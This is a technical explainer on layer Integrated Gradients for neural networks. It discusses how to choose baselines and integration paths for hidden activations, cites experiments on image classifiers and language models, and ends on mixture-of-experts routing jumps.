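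For `LayerIntegratedGradients`, the user supplies a baseline input, not a baseline activation. Captum runs the network on the baseline and the actual input, records the layer's activations for each, and divides the straight line between them into 50 steps by default. At each step, it runs the model on the actual input but replaces the layer's activations with the point on the line. The `multiply_by_inputs` option controls whether the average gradient is multiplied by $h_j - h_j'$. With the option off, the result is just the average gradient, but it generally differs from internal influence because the average is taken along the straight line between activations.

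`LayerConductance` uses the sum that Shrikumar and colleagues derived, except that Captum takes the gradient at the start of each step instead of the end. With four even steps, the product network's scores would be 0.22 and 0.53 instead of 0.47 and 0.78, but the difference shrinks toward zero as the number of steps grows. `InternalInfluence` uses the same line of inputs but averages the gradients without multiplying them by a change in activation.

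According to Captum's *Layer Attribution* page, `LayerConductance` can also return a "convergence delta", the gap between the sum of the scores and $F(x) - F(x')$. `LayerIntegratedGradients` can return one too, but `InternalInfluence` cannot, since its scores have no total to match. Using the delta as a check assumes that the input affects the output only through the chosen layer. In a transformer, this is true of the whole residual stream after a layer but not of a single feed-forward network, because the residual stream also carries information around it. For example, if the output is $x + h$ with $h = x^2$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1, the output changes by 2, but `LayerConductance` and `LayerIntegratedGradients` both give $h$ a score of 1. The gap of 1 is the part of the change that bypasses $h$, so more integration steps will not reduce it.

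## Choosing a baseline for hidden activations

As with inputs, attributions for a hidden layer explain the change in the model's output from a particular baseline. That baseline could be all zeros, the layer's average activations over a dataset, or its activations from another run of the model.

Suppose a layer has two units with activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the output is $h_1h_2$. If both activations are 2, the output is 4. The table gives the layer Integrated Gradients scores for three baselines.

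| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution to $h_1$ | Attribution to $h_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| $(1,0)$ | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| $(2,0)$ | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

On the line from $(1,0)$ to $(2,2)$, $h_1$ changes by 1 while $h_2$ averages 1, so $h_1$ gets $1 \times 1 = 1$. $h_2$ changes by 2 while $h_1$ averages 1.5, so $h_2$ gets $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. If the baseline is $(2,0)$ instead, $h_1$ gets 0 because it doesn't change. That is the right answer if we want to know why the output is 4 rather than 0 given that $h_1$ is 2, but it is misleading about whether the network uses $h_1$.

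Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a baseline at which the output is close to zero and which conveys a complete absence of signal. All three baselines in the table fully meet the first condition, so the choice between them depends on the second. But what "absence" means is much less obvious for a hidden unit than for a word or a pixel.

The baseline also determines which direction in the layer receives the attribution. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, used Integrated Gradients to measure how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. Its post *Interpretability* points out that hidden layers have no obviously correct set of coordinates. If we rotate the coordinates so that one axis runs from the baseline to the actual activation, only that coordinate changes along the line, and it receives the entire attribution. In the example, that axis is the diagonal when the baseline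 is $(0,0)$ and the $h_2$ axis when the baseline is $(2,0)$.

### Early work on images

The problem of choosing a baseline first arose with images, for which the usual baseline was a black picture. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, Distill, 2020) examined it using the image classifier Inception V4. A black pixel has the same value in a black baseline and in the input, so its attribution is zero even if it belongs to the object. As a result, the black parts of a killer whale got no credit for the label "killer whale". A baseline of any other constant colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour. In the article's medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but it would get no credit for a prediction of high risk if the baseline were also zero.

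Sturmfels and colleagues considered four replacements. The valid image farthest from the input avoids the blind spot, but it represents absence poorly because it contains a lot of information about the original. A blurred copy of the input gives less credit to pixels that resemble their neighbours. The other two use random noise, either uniform or centred on the input. Some noisy pixels will match the input by chance, but averaging over many draws reduces the effect of these matches.

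The article tested the baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the highest-scoring pixels and measuring how far the logit fell. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did well. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels with blurred ones, so a baseline may do well partly because it represents missing pixels the same way the test does. In a second test, which removed a box around the centre of the attributions, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores. The article doesn't name a best baseline.

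*Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2020) also compared black and noisy baselines. Goh and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 images with random noise and measured the area under the curve of the model's score, where lower is better. For the classifier DenseNet121, the area was 23.63 with a black baseline, 21.51 with one noise image and 21.54 with an average over five. Here too, the test and the better baseline used the same kind of noise. Goh and colleagues note that noise is as unlike the classifier's training images as a black image is. They suspect that no baseline is both consistent across all inputs and close to the data.

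### Zero activations

Zero has a clearer meaning for some hidden units than for a pixel. After a ReLU, a unit at zero is off and passes nothing to the next layer, so a zero baseline represents the absence of a signal. But a zero baseline still gives no attribution to a unit that is off, even though being off can affect the output. If the output is $1 - h$ and $h$ is 0, the unit gets an attribution of 0 from a baseline of 0, but an attribution of 1 from a baseline of 1, because switching it off raises the output from 0 to 1.

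The residual stream of a transformer has no such off state. Setting it to zero removes everything the model has computed so far, including parts that are similar for every input.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, object to an all-zero baseline for a hidden layer because there may be no identifiable input that produces it. For example, a unit that computes $x^2 + 1$ is never zero. They raise this objection against ODAM, a method that explains object detectors by multiplying gradients by activations, which they treat as single-step Integrated Gradients from zero. Unless we can identify the input that produces the baseline, we can't say what the method is comparing the image with.

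Apollo Research treats biases, the constants that a layer adds to its activations, as part of the activations and asks whether their baseline should also be zero. Suppose a layer contains $x$ and a constant unit that always equals 1, and the output is $x + 3 \cdot 1$. At $x = 2$, the output is 5, and a baseline of zero for both units attributes 2 to $x$ and 3 to the constant. If the constant's baseline is 1 instead, its attribution is zero and the attributions total 2. The zero baseline accounts for the whole output but compares it with a state in which the network's bias is missing.

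### The dataset mean

The baseline can set each hidden unit to its average activation over a dataset. This average then represents the absence of a signal, so a unit receives attribution only when its activation differs from the average. This is useful for units with large, nearly constant activations, which can dominate the attributions when the baseline is zero.

However, a baseline made of mean activations may not resemble any state the network produces. A unit that is 0 on half the inputs and 10 on the other half has a mean of 5, which never occurs. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that such unrealised mean states are common in high dimensions. The paper also applies a mean baseline to the Lorenz-63 system, three equations whose solution loops chaotically around two lobes. All three variables got little attribution near the centre, between the lobes, because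 the state there is close to the mean and there is little change to explain. These low scores do not imply that the model ignores the variables.

### Totals that differ between layers

Using the mean activation as the baseline at every layer also makes the baselines inconsistent with each other. As Apollo Research points out, a layer's mean activation usually differs from the activation the network would compute from the previous layer's mean.

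Suppose an input $x$ is 1 or −1 equally often, a hidden unit computes $h = x^2$, and the output equals $h$. The mean of $x$ is 0, but the mean of $h$ is 1 because $h$ is always 1. We can explain the output at $x = 1$ using either mean as the baseline. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ moves from its mean to 1, so the attribution to $x$ is 1. The attribution to $h$ is 0 because $h$ already equals its mean. Both calculations are complete and have no numerical error, but they explain different changes in the output, so comparing the scores across layers makes no sense.

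A baseline of zero at every layer can fail in the same way. The sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, maps 0 to 1/2. If a sigmoid unit has an activation of 0.9, its change from a zero baseline is 0.9, but the attributions to the layer below, also measured from zero, add up to only $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$. Apollo Research did not have a principled way to choose a baseline.

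Cui and Fan remove the inconsistency by choosing an input baseline $x'$ and using the activations it produces as the hidden baseline. The total attribution is then $F(x) - F(x')$ at every layer. Captum's `LayerIntegratedGradients` follows this rule, and conductance satisfies it by definition. In the example, $x' = 0$ gives a hidden baseline of 0 and a total of 1 at both layers, while $x' = -1$ gives a hidden baseline of 1 and a total of 0 at both. The rule doesn't guarantee a realistic baseline. For example, $x = 0$ never occurs in the data.

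Cui and Fan also drop the requirement that the output be near zero at the baseline. They work with DETR, an object detector that outputs boxes and class scores even for a completely black image. In their view, any input can serve as the baseline if the result is presented as an explanation of the difference between two outputs. They propose judging explanations by what amounts to the completeness residual, but this cannot help with choosing a baseline, because the residual is zero for every baseline in the product example.

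Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, tried passing a baseline from one step to the next within the layers of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model. They scored the attention and feed-forward steps separately, combined the scores, and measured how far the result was from the scores for the whole layer. The attention step used a token baseline, in which every position holds the representation of the token being explained. The feed-forward step started either from the attention output that this baseline produces or from zero. When the whole-layer scores also used the token baseline, the average distance over 1,700 sentences was 0.214 with either feed-forward baseline, and the choice of baseline for the attention step mattered more.

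This tie is weak evidence that consistency is unimportant. Suzuki and colleagues rescaled all scores to add up to 1 before comparing them, which removes the differences in totals that make layers inconsistent. Their token baseline also gives the token being explained an attribution of zero, because that token doesn't change along the path. In some versions of the method, they had to fill in an estimate instead.

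### Blank and masked inputs

If the baseline activations come from an input, we still have to choose an input that represents absence. For text, the usual choices replace every token with a padding token, a mask token or a zero embedding. We then run the model on this input and record the activations at the chosen layer. In text generation, we can blank out only the prompt and keep the generated prefix fixed. Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients, a method for masked diffusion language models, takes its baseline activations from a masked prompt.

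*Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues for using the mask token rather than the padding token as the baseline in BERT and other models trained to fill in masked words. Training doesn't update the padding embedding, so it may be close to some words and far from others by chance, whereas the mask embedding is trained to stand in for any word. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) also argues for the mask token, but on the grounds that training may have changed the padding embedding.

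The 2024 paper supports its preference with measurements of the model's output on baseline inputs of different lengths. With one token, the output was 1.36 for the mask and 1.40 for padding, so neither was neutral. The outputs were 0.05 and 0.80 at 25 tokens, and 0.07 and 1.12 at 100 tokens, so the mask was much closer to neutral on the longer inputs. But as the product example shows, a neutral output does not determine how the credit should be split.

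Guide Labs, which developed the diffusion language model Steerling-8B, makes a stronger case for the mask baseline in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. If we replace a token with an input that was absent from training, the change in output may reflect the unfamiliarity of the new input rather than the contribution of the original token. Steerling is trained to predict masked tokens, so it also learns to treat a mask as missing information. Autoregressive models, which predict the next token from left to right, normally have no such training. Guide Labs argues that zero embeddings and padding tokens are therefore unfamiliar inputs that these models never learned to treat as missing information.

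This is a good reason to prefer the mask as a starting point in a model trained that way, but it applies only to the two ends of the path from the mask to the actual token. In training, a position holds either the mask embedding or a token's embedding, never a blend of the two, so the Guide Labs paper is wrong to describe the whole path as made up of states the model was trained on. In a hidden layer, a masked input likewise produces the starting activations but usually not the points on the line between them and the actual ones.

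Masking an entire prompt may also be less familiar to the model than masking one token. Steerling's training divides each text into blocks, draws a separate masking rate for each block evenly between 0 and 1, and masks each token in the block at that rate. The probability that all $b$ tokens in a block are masked is therefore

$$\int_0^1 t^b\,dt = \frac{1}{b+1}.$$

With blocks of 31 tokens, for example, this chance is 1 in 32 for one block and about 1 in 33,000 for three blocks at once. A baseline that masks a long prompt would therefore be rare in training, even though individual masks appear constantly.

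The paper's formula interpolates one token's embedding and does not specify whether the other tokens move with it. If the others stay at their actual values, then by completeness the token's score equals the change in the logit from masking that token alone. Two runs of the model would give the same number without any integration, and the blended embeddings, which the model was not trained on, would not affect it. If all the tokens move together, the blends do affect how the credit is divided.

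Guide Labs also stands to benefit from the argument, because it presents the trained mask as an advantage of its own kind of model. A direct test would compute attributions from mask and zero baselines in the same generative model and check both against the effects of changing the input. No such test seems to have been published. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) comes closest, evaluating attribution methods on text classifiers. It includes eight versions of Integrated Gradients, combining a zero or mask-type baseline, 100 or 1,000 steps, and a probability or logit as the target score. This design separates the effect of the baseline from the effects of the other settings, but it tests classifiers rather than a model that learned to generate text by filling in masks.

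### Integrating from zero embeddings

*Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence of what can go wrong with a zero baseline in autoregressive models. It examines a prompt for which LLaMA-3.2 1B may describe a person as "liberal". Gradient magnitude at the actual input highlighted the word "Columbia". Integrated Gradients from zero embeddings gave disproportionately high scores to the earliest tokens, which obscured "Columbia".

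To find out why, Liu and colleagues looked at the gradients at individual points on the path. About 1% of the way from zero to the actual input, the gradients were large and concentrated on the first few positions, and they decayed roughly exponentially along the text. Around the middle of the path, the highest scores often went to function words such as "and". Liu and colleagues attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of language models to attend heavily to the first tokens, whatever they are. Transformers also rescale the input of each layer to a standard size, which may be why the gradients are so large near zero, since a tiny change to a tiny vector can greatly change the rescaled version.

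This diagnosis rests on one example, but the paper also has a broader test. For six models, Liu and colleagues replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and measured how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They used 1,000 passages with a missing last word and 1,000 German-to-English translations. The test also included the gradient at the actual input times the input, which equals Integrated Gradients from zero with a single step. Comparing the two therefore isolates the effect of the other 19 points on the path. In the table, a larger fall is better.

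| Model | Last word, 20 steps | Last word, 1 step | Translation, 20 steps | Translation, 1 step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | 1.19 | 1.28 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | 0.69 | 1.12 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.71 | 1.72 | 1.36 | 1.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 0.69 | 1.56 | 0.87 | 1.36 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

The extra steps made almost no difference in the Qwen models but made results much worse in LLaMA-3.2 3B and Gemma-3 1B. When Liu and colleagues replaced tokens with padding instead of zeros, LLaMA-3.2 3B still did much worse on missing words, scoring 0.77 with 20 steps and 1.32 with one. The gap for Gemma-3 1B disappeared, with scores of 0.81 and 0.80. They conclude that Integrated Gradients performs poorly for large language models, which is too general. It beat every other method in the study on translation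 with Gemma-3 4B, and the extra steps made results worse under both kinds of replacement only in the LLaMA models.

Liu and colleagues also score each token by the Euclidean norm of its attributions across embedding dimensions, rather than by their usual sum. Positive and negative attributions that would cancel in a sum both increase the norm, so the scores don't satisfy completeness, and an early token with a high score may have had little net effect on the logit. The experiments set input embeddings to zero, so they are a reason for caution about zero baselines in deeper layers but don't measure what happens there.

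### A contrasting prompt

The baseline can come from a second, meaningful prompt, so it doesn't have to represent absence for every input. Arora, Wu and colleagues did this when they compared "The parents" with "The parent" to find the neurons behind verb agreement. The attributions then reflect only what differs between the two prompts. Both sets of activations come from real text, unlike zeros or averages.

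*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested attribution methods on autoregressive models by erasing input tokens, replacing them with unknown or mask tokens, or having another model write substitutes. For instruction-tuned models, the altered inputs counted as out of distribution unless a model had written the substitutes. The ranking of attribution methods also depended on the type of replacement. The study used these replacements for testing, and its Integrated Gradients baseline was a zero vector. Still, the results give reason to doubt that a masked prompt is neutral for instruction-tuned models.

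With a contrasting prompt as the baseline, layer Integrated Gradients gives no credit to a unit that has the same activation in both prompts. The last row of the product table shows this weakness. If both prompts set $h_1$ to 2, $h_1$ gets a score of zero, even though the output would be zero without it. Similarly, a unit that detects that the sentence has a subject could be essential for verb agreement and still score zero, because "The parent" has a subject too. The contrasting prompt therefore has to differ from the original in whatever the question is about. The two prompts must also line up token by token, because the method subtracts activations at each position.

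### An average over many baselines

Instead of settling on one baseline, we can compute attributions from many and average them. If $D$ is a distribution of baseline inputs and $\mathrm{LIG}_j(x, x')$ is the layer Integrated Gradients score of unit $j$ with baseline input $x'$, the averaged score is

$$\overline{\mathrm{LIG}}_j(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{LIG}_j(x, x')\big].$$

The averaged scores add up to $F(x)$ minus the average output over the baselines. This total is the same at every layer, so averaging over baselines keeps the typical case as the reference and avoids the inconsistency that comes from using each layer's mean activation as its baseline. In the example with $h = x^2$, using both 1 and −1 as baselines gives a total of 0 at the input and at the hidden unit.

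Averaging the attributions from several baselines can give a different result from using the average baseline. In the product network at $(2,2)$, the baseline $(0,0)$ gives scores of 2 and 2, and the baseline $(2,2)$ gives 0 and 0, so the average scores are 1 and 1. The average baseline, $(1,1)$, gives 1.5 and 1.5. The totals differ because the average output over the two baselines is 2, while the output at the average baseline is 1.

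For inputs, this method is called expected gradients, and the baselines are usually training examples. To save computation, it repeatedly draws one random baseline and one random point on the path, then averages the results. Sturmfels and colleagues found that it needs more samples to reach the correct total than using a single baseline does. They also used it to show why attributions that look right can be wrong, by training a network on handwritten digits after altering the top-left corner of each image to reveal its label. Expected gradients highlighted the corner, which the network relied on, while a simple edge detector traced the digit and looked more convincing.

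*FRInGe* (2026) credits expected gradients with improving stability. It also describes Shapley Integrated Gradients, a related method that builds its set of baselines to approximate the combinations of features used in the Shapley value. Both methods still require choosing where the baselines come from. An average over general web text compares a prompt with typical text, while an average over other questions of the same type compares it with those questions and gives less credit to the format they share.

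Averaging attributions over several baselines can also hide disagreement between them. In the product network, the average attributions for baselines $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$ are 1 and 3, the same as those from the single baseline $(1,0)$. But the attribution to $h_1$ is 2 with the first baseline and 0 with the second, so the average of 1 matches neither.

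## Choosing a path, and the error of integrating along it

For a given layer and baseline, every path gives the same total attribution, but different paths can divide it differently among the units. Suppose the output is the product of two hidden units, $h_1h_2$, and both units go from 0 to 1. Along the straight line, each unit gets 1/2. If $h_1$ moves first, the output stays at 0 because $h_2$ is still 0, so $h_1$ gets 0. Then $h_2$ moves while $h_1$ is 1, so $h_2$ gets 1. Moving $h_2$ first reverses these attributions.

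The path matters here because the units interact: the slope with respect to one depends on the value of the other. If the output were a function of $h_1$ plus a function of $h_2$, every path would give the same scores. Axiotis, Abu-al-haija and colleagues (2023), in *Greedy PIG*, put a number on this. They describe each feature by a variable $s_i$ that goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual value, and compare its straight-line score with the effect of switching on that feature alone. With $g$ as the output, the difference is at most

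$$\frac12\,\max\,\Big|\sum_{j\neq i}\frac{\partial^2 g}{\partial s_i\,\partial s_j}\Big| ,$$

where the maximum is over all points between baseline and actual value and over all features. In the product, the mixed derivative is 1, so the bound is 1/2. The straight line gives $h_1$ a score of 1/2, while switching on $h_1$ alone changes nothing, so the difference is as large as the bound allows.

### The rotation argument

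Apollo Research's post argues that in activation space the straight line is the only acceptable path. The argument has five steps.

1. An attribution method should satisfy implementation invariance, completeness, linearity and dummy.
2. By Friedman's theorem, a method with these properties follows a monotone path or averages over several monotone paths.
3. A hidden layer has no privileged coordinates, so we may describe its activations along any set of perpendicular axes.
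4. If one axis points from the baseline to the actual activation, the coordinate along that axis should get the whole attribution. The other coordinates are inactive and should get zero.
5. Any monotone path that bends gives a non-zero score to some coordinate that should get zero, so only the straight line remains.

In the comments on the post, one reader rejected completeness and doubted that any sensible method could have it. Someone replied, without much confidence, that completeness keeps attributions properly normalised. The argument assumes completeness, so it won't persuade anyone who rejects it.

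The appeal to Friedman also needs non-decreasing positivity, the extra axiom that Lundstrom and colleagues added to exclude paths that double back.

The claim about coordinates is more plausible for the residual stream than for a layer of ReLU units. ReLU acts on each unit separately, so the individual units are special directions.

Read literally, the rotation requirement does not exclude any monotone method. In the rotated coordinates, only one coordinate differs between the baseline and the activation. A monotone path cannot change the others, so every monotone method attributes the whole change in output to that coordinate, even the method that changes one coordinate at a time. To exclude bent paths, we have to choose a path in the original coordinates and keep the same curve when we rotate the axes.

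Even then, the last step of Apollo Research's proof sketch has a gap. It assumes that monotone paths never give negative scores, so averaging over paths cannot cancel an unwanted positive score. But a path that is monotone in the original coordinates can move away from the rotated axis and come back, so its scores can be negative. Take $u = h_1 + h_2$ and $v = h_2 - h_1$, which are the original axes turned by 45 degrees and stretched. From $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, $v$ starts and ends at 0. For the function $uv$, moving $h_2$ first gives $v$ a score of −1, and moving $h_1$ first gives it +1. Averaging the two paths gives 0, so this function does not rule out averaging over paths.

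The function $uv^2$ closes the gap. Along a monotone path, $u$ never falls. Integrating by parts, with $v = 0$ at both ends, gives the score of $v$ as

$$\int 2uv\,dv = -\int v^2\,du .$$

This is negative for every monotone path that leaves the straight line, so no average of such paths can be zero. Changing one unit at a time gives $v$ a score of −2/3 in either order, while the straight line gives it 0. The same construction works with more units. Apollo's conclusion therefore holds, but only with the additional axiom and a requirement that the path stay the same when the axes are rotated.

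This still doesn't refute conductance. The induced path is just as independent of the axes as the straight line, because the network traces the same curve whichever coordinates we use. The requirement that excludes it is that a coordinate with the same value at both ends get zero. Suppose the input $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and the hidden units are $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$. For the function $uv^2$, the induced path gives $v$ a score of −1/15, even though $v$ is zero at both ends. A defender of conductance can reply that $v$ was not zero along the way, so it should get some credit. The disagreement is about whether an attribution should depend on anything besides the two endpoints and the layers above.

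Apollo Research accepts that, under its requirement, the direction that matters for a single input is always the one in which the activation points, so every activation would become its own feature. In the discussion, Apollo's side calls this clearly nonsense, and its method instead looks for a small set of directions that the network reuses across many inputs. The method combines the scores from many inputs by taking their root mean square, which prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling but gives up completeness.

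### Activations the network never produces

The main objection to the straight line is that it passes through activations the lower layers never produce, as in the network with $h_1 = x$ and $h_2 = x^2$. At those points, the gradient describes how the upper layers would respond to activations they never received in training.

Apollo Research has a related worry that methods that behave badly under rotation can move a network's activations out of the subspace where they usually lie. The straight line is less prone to this than changing one unit at a time. If both endpoints lie in a flat subspace, such as a plane, so does the line between them, while changing a single unit can leave the plane at once. But if the activations lie on a curved surface, the straight line leaves it too.

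Every point on the induced path is an activation that the network computes from some input, but that input can be artificial, such as a dimmed photograph or a sentence whose embeddings are all one-tenth of their normal size. Liu and colleagues found distortions near zero embeddings at inputs of this kind, and conductance with a zero baseline takes its gradients at the same inputs. The induced path therefore keeps the lower and upper layers consistent with each other without keeping either close to the training data.

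### Paths that stay near real words

Several methods replace the straight line between embeddings with a path through more realistic inputs. Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, build a path that stays close to real words. They start from the actual word's embedding and choose one of its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary as an anchor. They keep each coordinate of the anchor that lies between the current word and the baseline, and replace the others with the current word's value moved $1/m$ of the way to the baseline, where $m$ is the number of steps. The adjusted anchor is the next point on the path, and the search continues from the original anchor.

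They tested this on three language models and three sets of film reviews, with the padding token as the baseline. For DistilBERT on short review sentences, the average distance from a path point to the nearest real word fell from 0.344 to about 0.23. They then blanked out the highest-scoring 20% of words and measured the change in the log-probability of the predicted class (lower is better). Ordinary Integrated Gradients scored −0.950, and the better version of their method scored −1.259. Their method scored best in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset.

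It is less clear that nearness to related words caused the improvement. On longer reviews, Sanyal and Ren also tried drawing anchors at random from the whole vocabulary. This scored −0.834, compared with −0.878 for the best version and −0.446 for ordinary Integrated Gradients, so most of the gain did not depend on choosing neighbouring words.

The baseline also mattered more than the path. Joseph Enguehard's *Sequential Integrated Gradients* repeated the comparison on the same models and datasets with the mask token as the baseline. Ordinary Integrated Gradients then beat the discretized version on this measure in all nine combinations of model and dataset.

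Enguehard is concerned that moving every word at once can produce a blend whose meaning differs from the original sentence's. His method gives each word a separate baseline, which is the original sentence with only that word masked. It moves that word's embedding in a straight line while the others stay at their actual values. The method beat ordinary Integrated Gradients in eight of the nine combinations.

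Only one word moves at a time, so each word's total score, before Enguehard's final rescaling, is the change in output from masking that word. This helps explain the method's good results, because the test also masks words, although it masks several together. The word scores do not add up to the change from masking the whole sentence.

### Paths that depend on the model

In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues trace noise in image attributions to the path itself. Along much of the line from a black image to a photograph, the classifier's output hardly changes, but its gradients with respect to individual pixels remain large. The researchers found that these gradients are correlated across steps, so they don't cancel as unrelated gradients would tend to, and irrelevant pixels accumulate scores.

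Their method takes the pixels that have not yet reached their actual values and moves only the 10% with the smallest gradients, then recomputes the gradients and repeats. To keep the path from straying too far from the straight line, the user can divide the line into segments and run the procedure within each one, so that the path returns to the line at points called anchors. Each step depends on the previous one, so the steps for one image cannot run in parallel.

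The product of two units shows how sensitive this rule can be. At $(0,0)$ both gradients are zero, so the units tie and move together, and each gets a score of 1/2. But if $h_1$ moves slightly ahead, the gradient with respect to $h_2$ becomes the larger of the two. The rule then keeps moving $h_1$ until it reaches 1, and the scores become 0 and 1.

Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the scores with human markings of where the object is. They measured the match by the area under a curve, where an area of 1 is a perfect match. For the Inception classifier, the area rose from 0.655 to 0.712. On retina scans for diabetic eye disease, it fell from 0.833 to 0.619 without anchors but rose to 0.863 with 20 anchors. The area is larger when the scores fall on the object, which isn't necessarily the part of the image that the model used.

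They also tested closed paths, which go from an image through two random points and back. They argue that every feature should get zero from a closed path, because the average over all possible closed paths is zero. Straight segments don't guarantee this. For the product of two units, going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$, then to $(1,1)$ and straight back gives the first unit −1/2 and the second 1/2. On Inception, the mean squared error was about four times as large for straight segments as for guided ones. However, a method that gave every feature zero would have no error on this test.

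Zhuo and Ge (2024) construct the baseline and the path together in *IG²*. They choose a reference example from another class and run it through the network to get its activations in the second-to-last layer. They then change the actual input by gradient descent so that its activations in that layer approach those of the reference. The successive inputs form the path, and the last one is the baseline. The method integrates back along this path, from the baseline to the actual input.

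Zhuo and Ge illustrate the benefit with the function $\max(x_1, x_2 - 1)$ at $(3,3)$. On the straight line from $(0,0)$, $x_1$ is always larger than $x_2 - 1$, so $x_2$ gets no credit. The path of IG² ends at $(0,1)$ instead, and $x_2$ gets some credit. On ImageNet photographs, IG² had an agreement with human markings of 0.805, compared with 0.536 for ordinary Integrated Gradients and 0.666 for straight lines from examples of another class. Since IG² changes both the baseline and the path, these figures don't isolate the effect of the path, though Zhuo and Ge report a separate experiment in which both changes helped.

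Attribution methods are generally not linear when their path depends on the model. The path for the sum of two models can differ from the path for either model alone, so the attributions for the sum need not equal the sum of the two models' attributions. Friedman's theorem and the rotation argument both assume linearity, so they do not apply to Guided Integrated Gradients or IG².

Greedy PIG, from Axiotis and colleagues, instead adapts by running Integrated Gradients in rounds. After each round, it fixes the highest-scoring features at their actual values and then integrates over the rest. This helps when features are redundant. If the output depends only on the largest of several identical features, the ordinary method gives them equal scores, and these copies can fill all the top places in the ranking. Once Greedy PIG has fixed one copy at its actual value, the others add nothing to the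 output.

Other recent methods use generative models to find realistic paths. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, object that the guided method still passes through unrealistic images. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) lists alternatives, including paths that gradually sharpen a blurred image and paths through the internal space of an image generator.

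*Beyond Single Path Integrated Gradients for Reliable Input Attribution* (Jeon, Jeong and Choi, 2023) proposed sampling random paths to make attributions more reliable. *Diffusion Integrated Gradients* (Kim, Lee and Choi, 2026) trains a diffusion model to generate paths. The training examples are random paths from a stick-breaking process, which repeatedly breaks a random piece off what is left of a fixed length. Users can guide the trained model as it generates a path. This method uses a diffusion model to explain an image classifier, whereas Diffusion Layer Integrated Gradients explains a diffusion language model.

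None of the reported experiments with these methods scored hidden activations. The discretized and sequential methods scored word embeddings, and the guided and diffusion-generated paths were tested on images. IG² uses a hidden layer to steer its path but scores the inputs. The guided rule would work on a hidden layer without changes to its mathematics. The discretized method would need a replacement for the vocabulary, such as a collection of recorded activations, because a hidden layer has no fixed list of valid points.

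### How many steps to use

Using a finite number of steps adds a separate error. For the product of two units, taking the gradient at the end of each of $m$ steps gives each unit an attribution of $(m+1)/(2m)$ instead of 1/2. The total is $1 + 1/m$, so the completeness residual is 0.05 at 20 steps and 0.005 at 200. Taking the gradient at the middle of each step gives exactly 1/2 here, because the gradient changes at a constant rate along the path.

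A smaller residual doesn't necessarily mean a more useful ranking. When Enguehard increased the steps for ordinary Integrated Gradients on BERT from 50 to 250, the residual fell from 0.304 to 0.055, but the score on the word-masking test only moved from −0.981 to −0.999. Sequential Integrated Gradients with 10 steps per word took about as much computation as the 250-step version and scored −1.14, even though its residual was 4.93.

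With discretized paths, using more steps can make the residual larger, because each additional step moves to another anchor word and lengthens the path instead of sampling the same path more finely. Sanyal and Ren keep the path fixed and insert the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring points. Doing this three times to a 30-point path reduced the residual from 4.9% of the output change to 3.7%, then 2.8%, then 1.9%. The word-masking score worsened slightly, from −1.259 to −1.181. They aimed for an average residual of at most 5%, following Sundararajan and colleagues.

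### Jumps in the output

Using more steps cannot remove the residual caused by a jump in the output. Suppose the output is $h$ when $h$ is below 1/2 and $h + 1$ otherwise. As $h$ goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 2. But the slope is 1 on both sides of the jump, so the computed attribution is 1 and the residual is 1, however many steps we use.

In general, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output along the path, and suppose it has jumps of sizes $J_1, \dots, J_r$ but is otherwise smooth. Applying the fundamental theorem of calculus between the jumps gives

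$$\int_0^1 g'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = g(1) - g(0) - \sum_{k=1}^{r} J_k .$$

The total of the computed attributions therefore approaches the output change minus the sum of the jumps. A zero residual doesn't rule out jumps. If the output jumps up by 1 and later down by 1, the missing amounts cancel in the total, but the attributions of individual units may still be wrong.

ReLU creates a kink, where the slope changes suddenly, but not a jump. Jumps arise when a model's computation includes a discrete step, such as rounding a number or selecting a component. The method as usually stated excludes such cases, and Sarpong and Commey list differentiability along the path among its assumptions. Sanyal and Ren mention a 2019 extension by John Merrill and colleagues that covers certain discontinuous functions used in finance.

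### Expert routing

Mixture-of-experts language models make discrete choices of this kind. Each mixture-of-experts layer has many smaller networks, called experts, in place of a single feed-forward network. A router scores the experts for each token, selects the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs using weights derived from the scores. As the input moves along the path, one expert's score can overtake another's, and the first expert then replaces the second in the selection. The two experts have equal scores and weights at that point, but their outputs generally differ, so the layer's output jumps by the weight times the difference between their outputs.

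In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Giang Nguyen of Guide Labs measured the effect in OLMoE-1B-7B, an open mixture-of-experts model. The model answered 60 factual questions in up to 16 tokens each. Nguyen attributed the logit of every generated token along a straight line from zero embeddings. For each question, he added up the sizes of the residuals and divided by the total size of the output changes.

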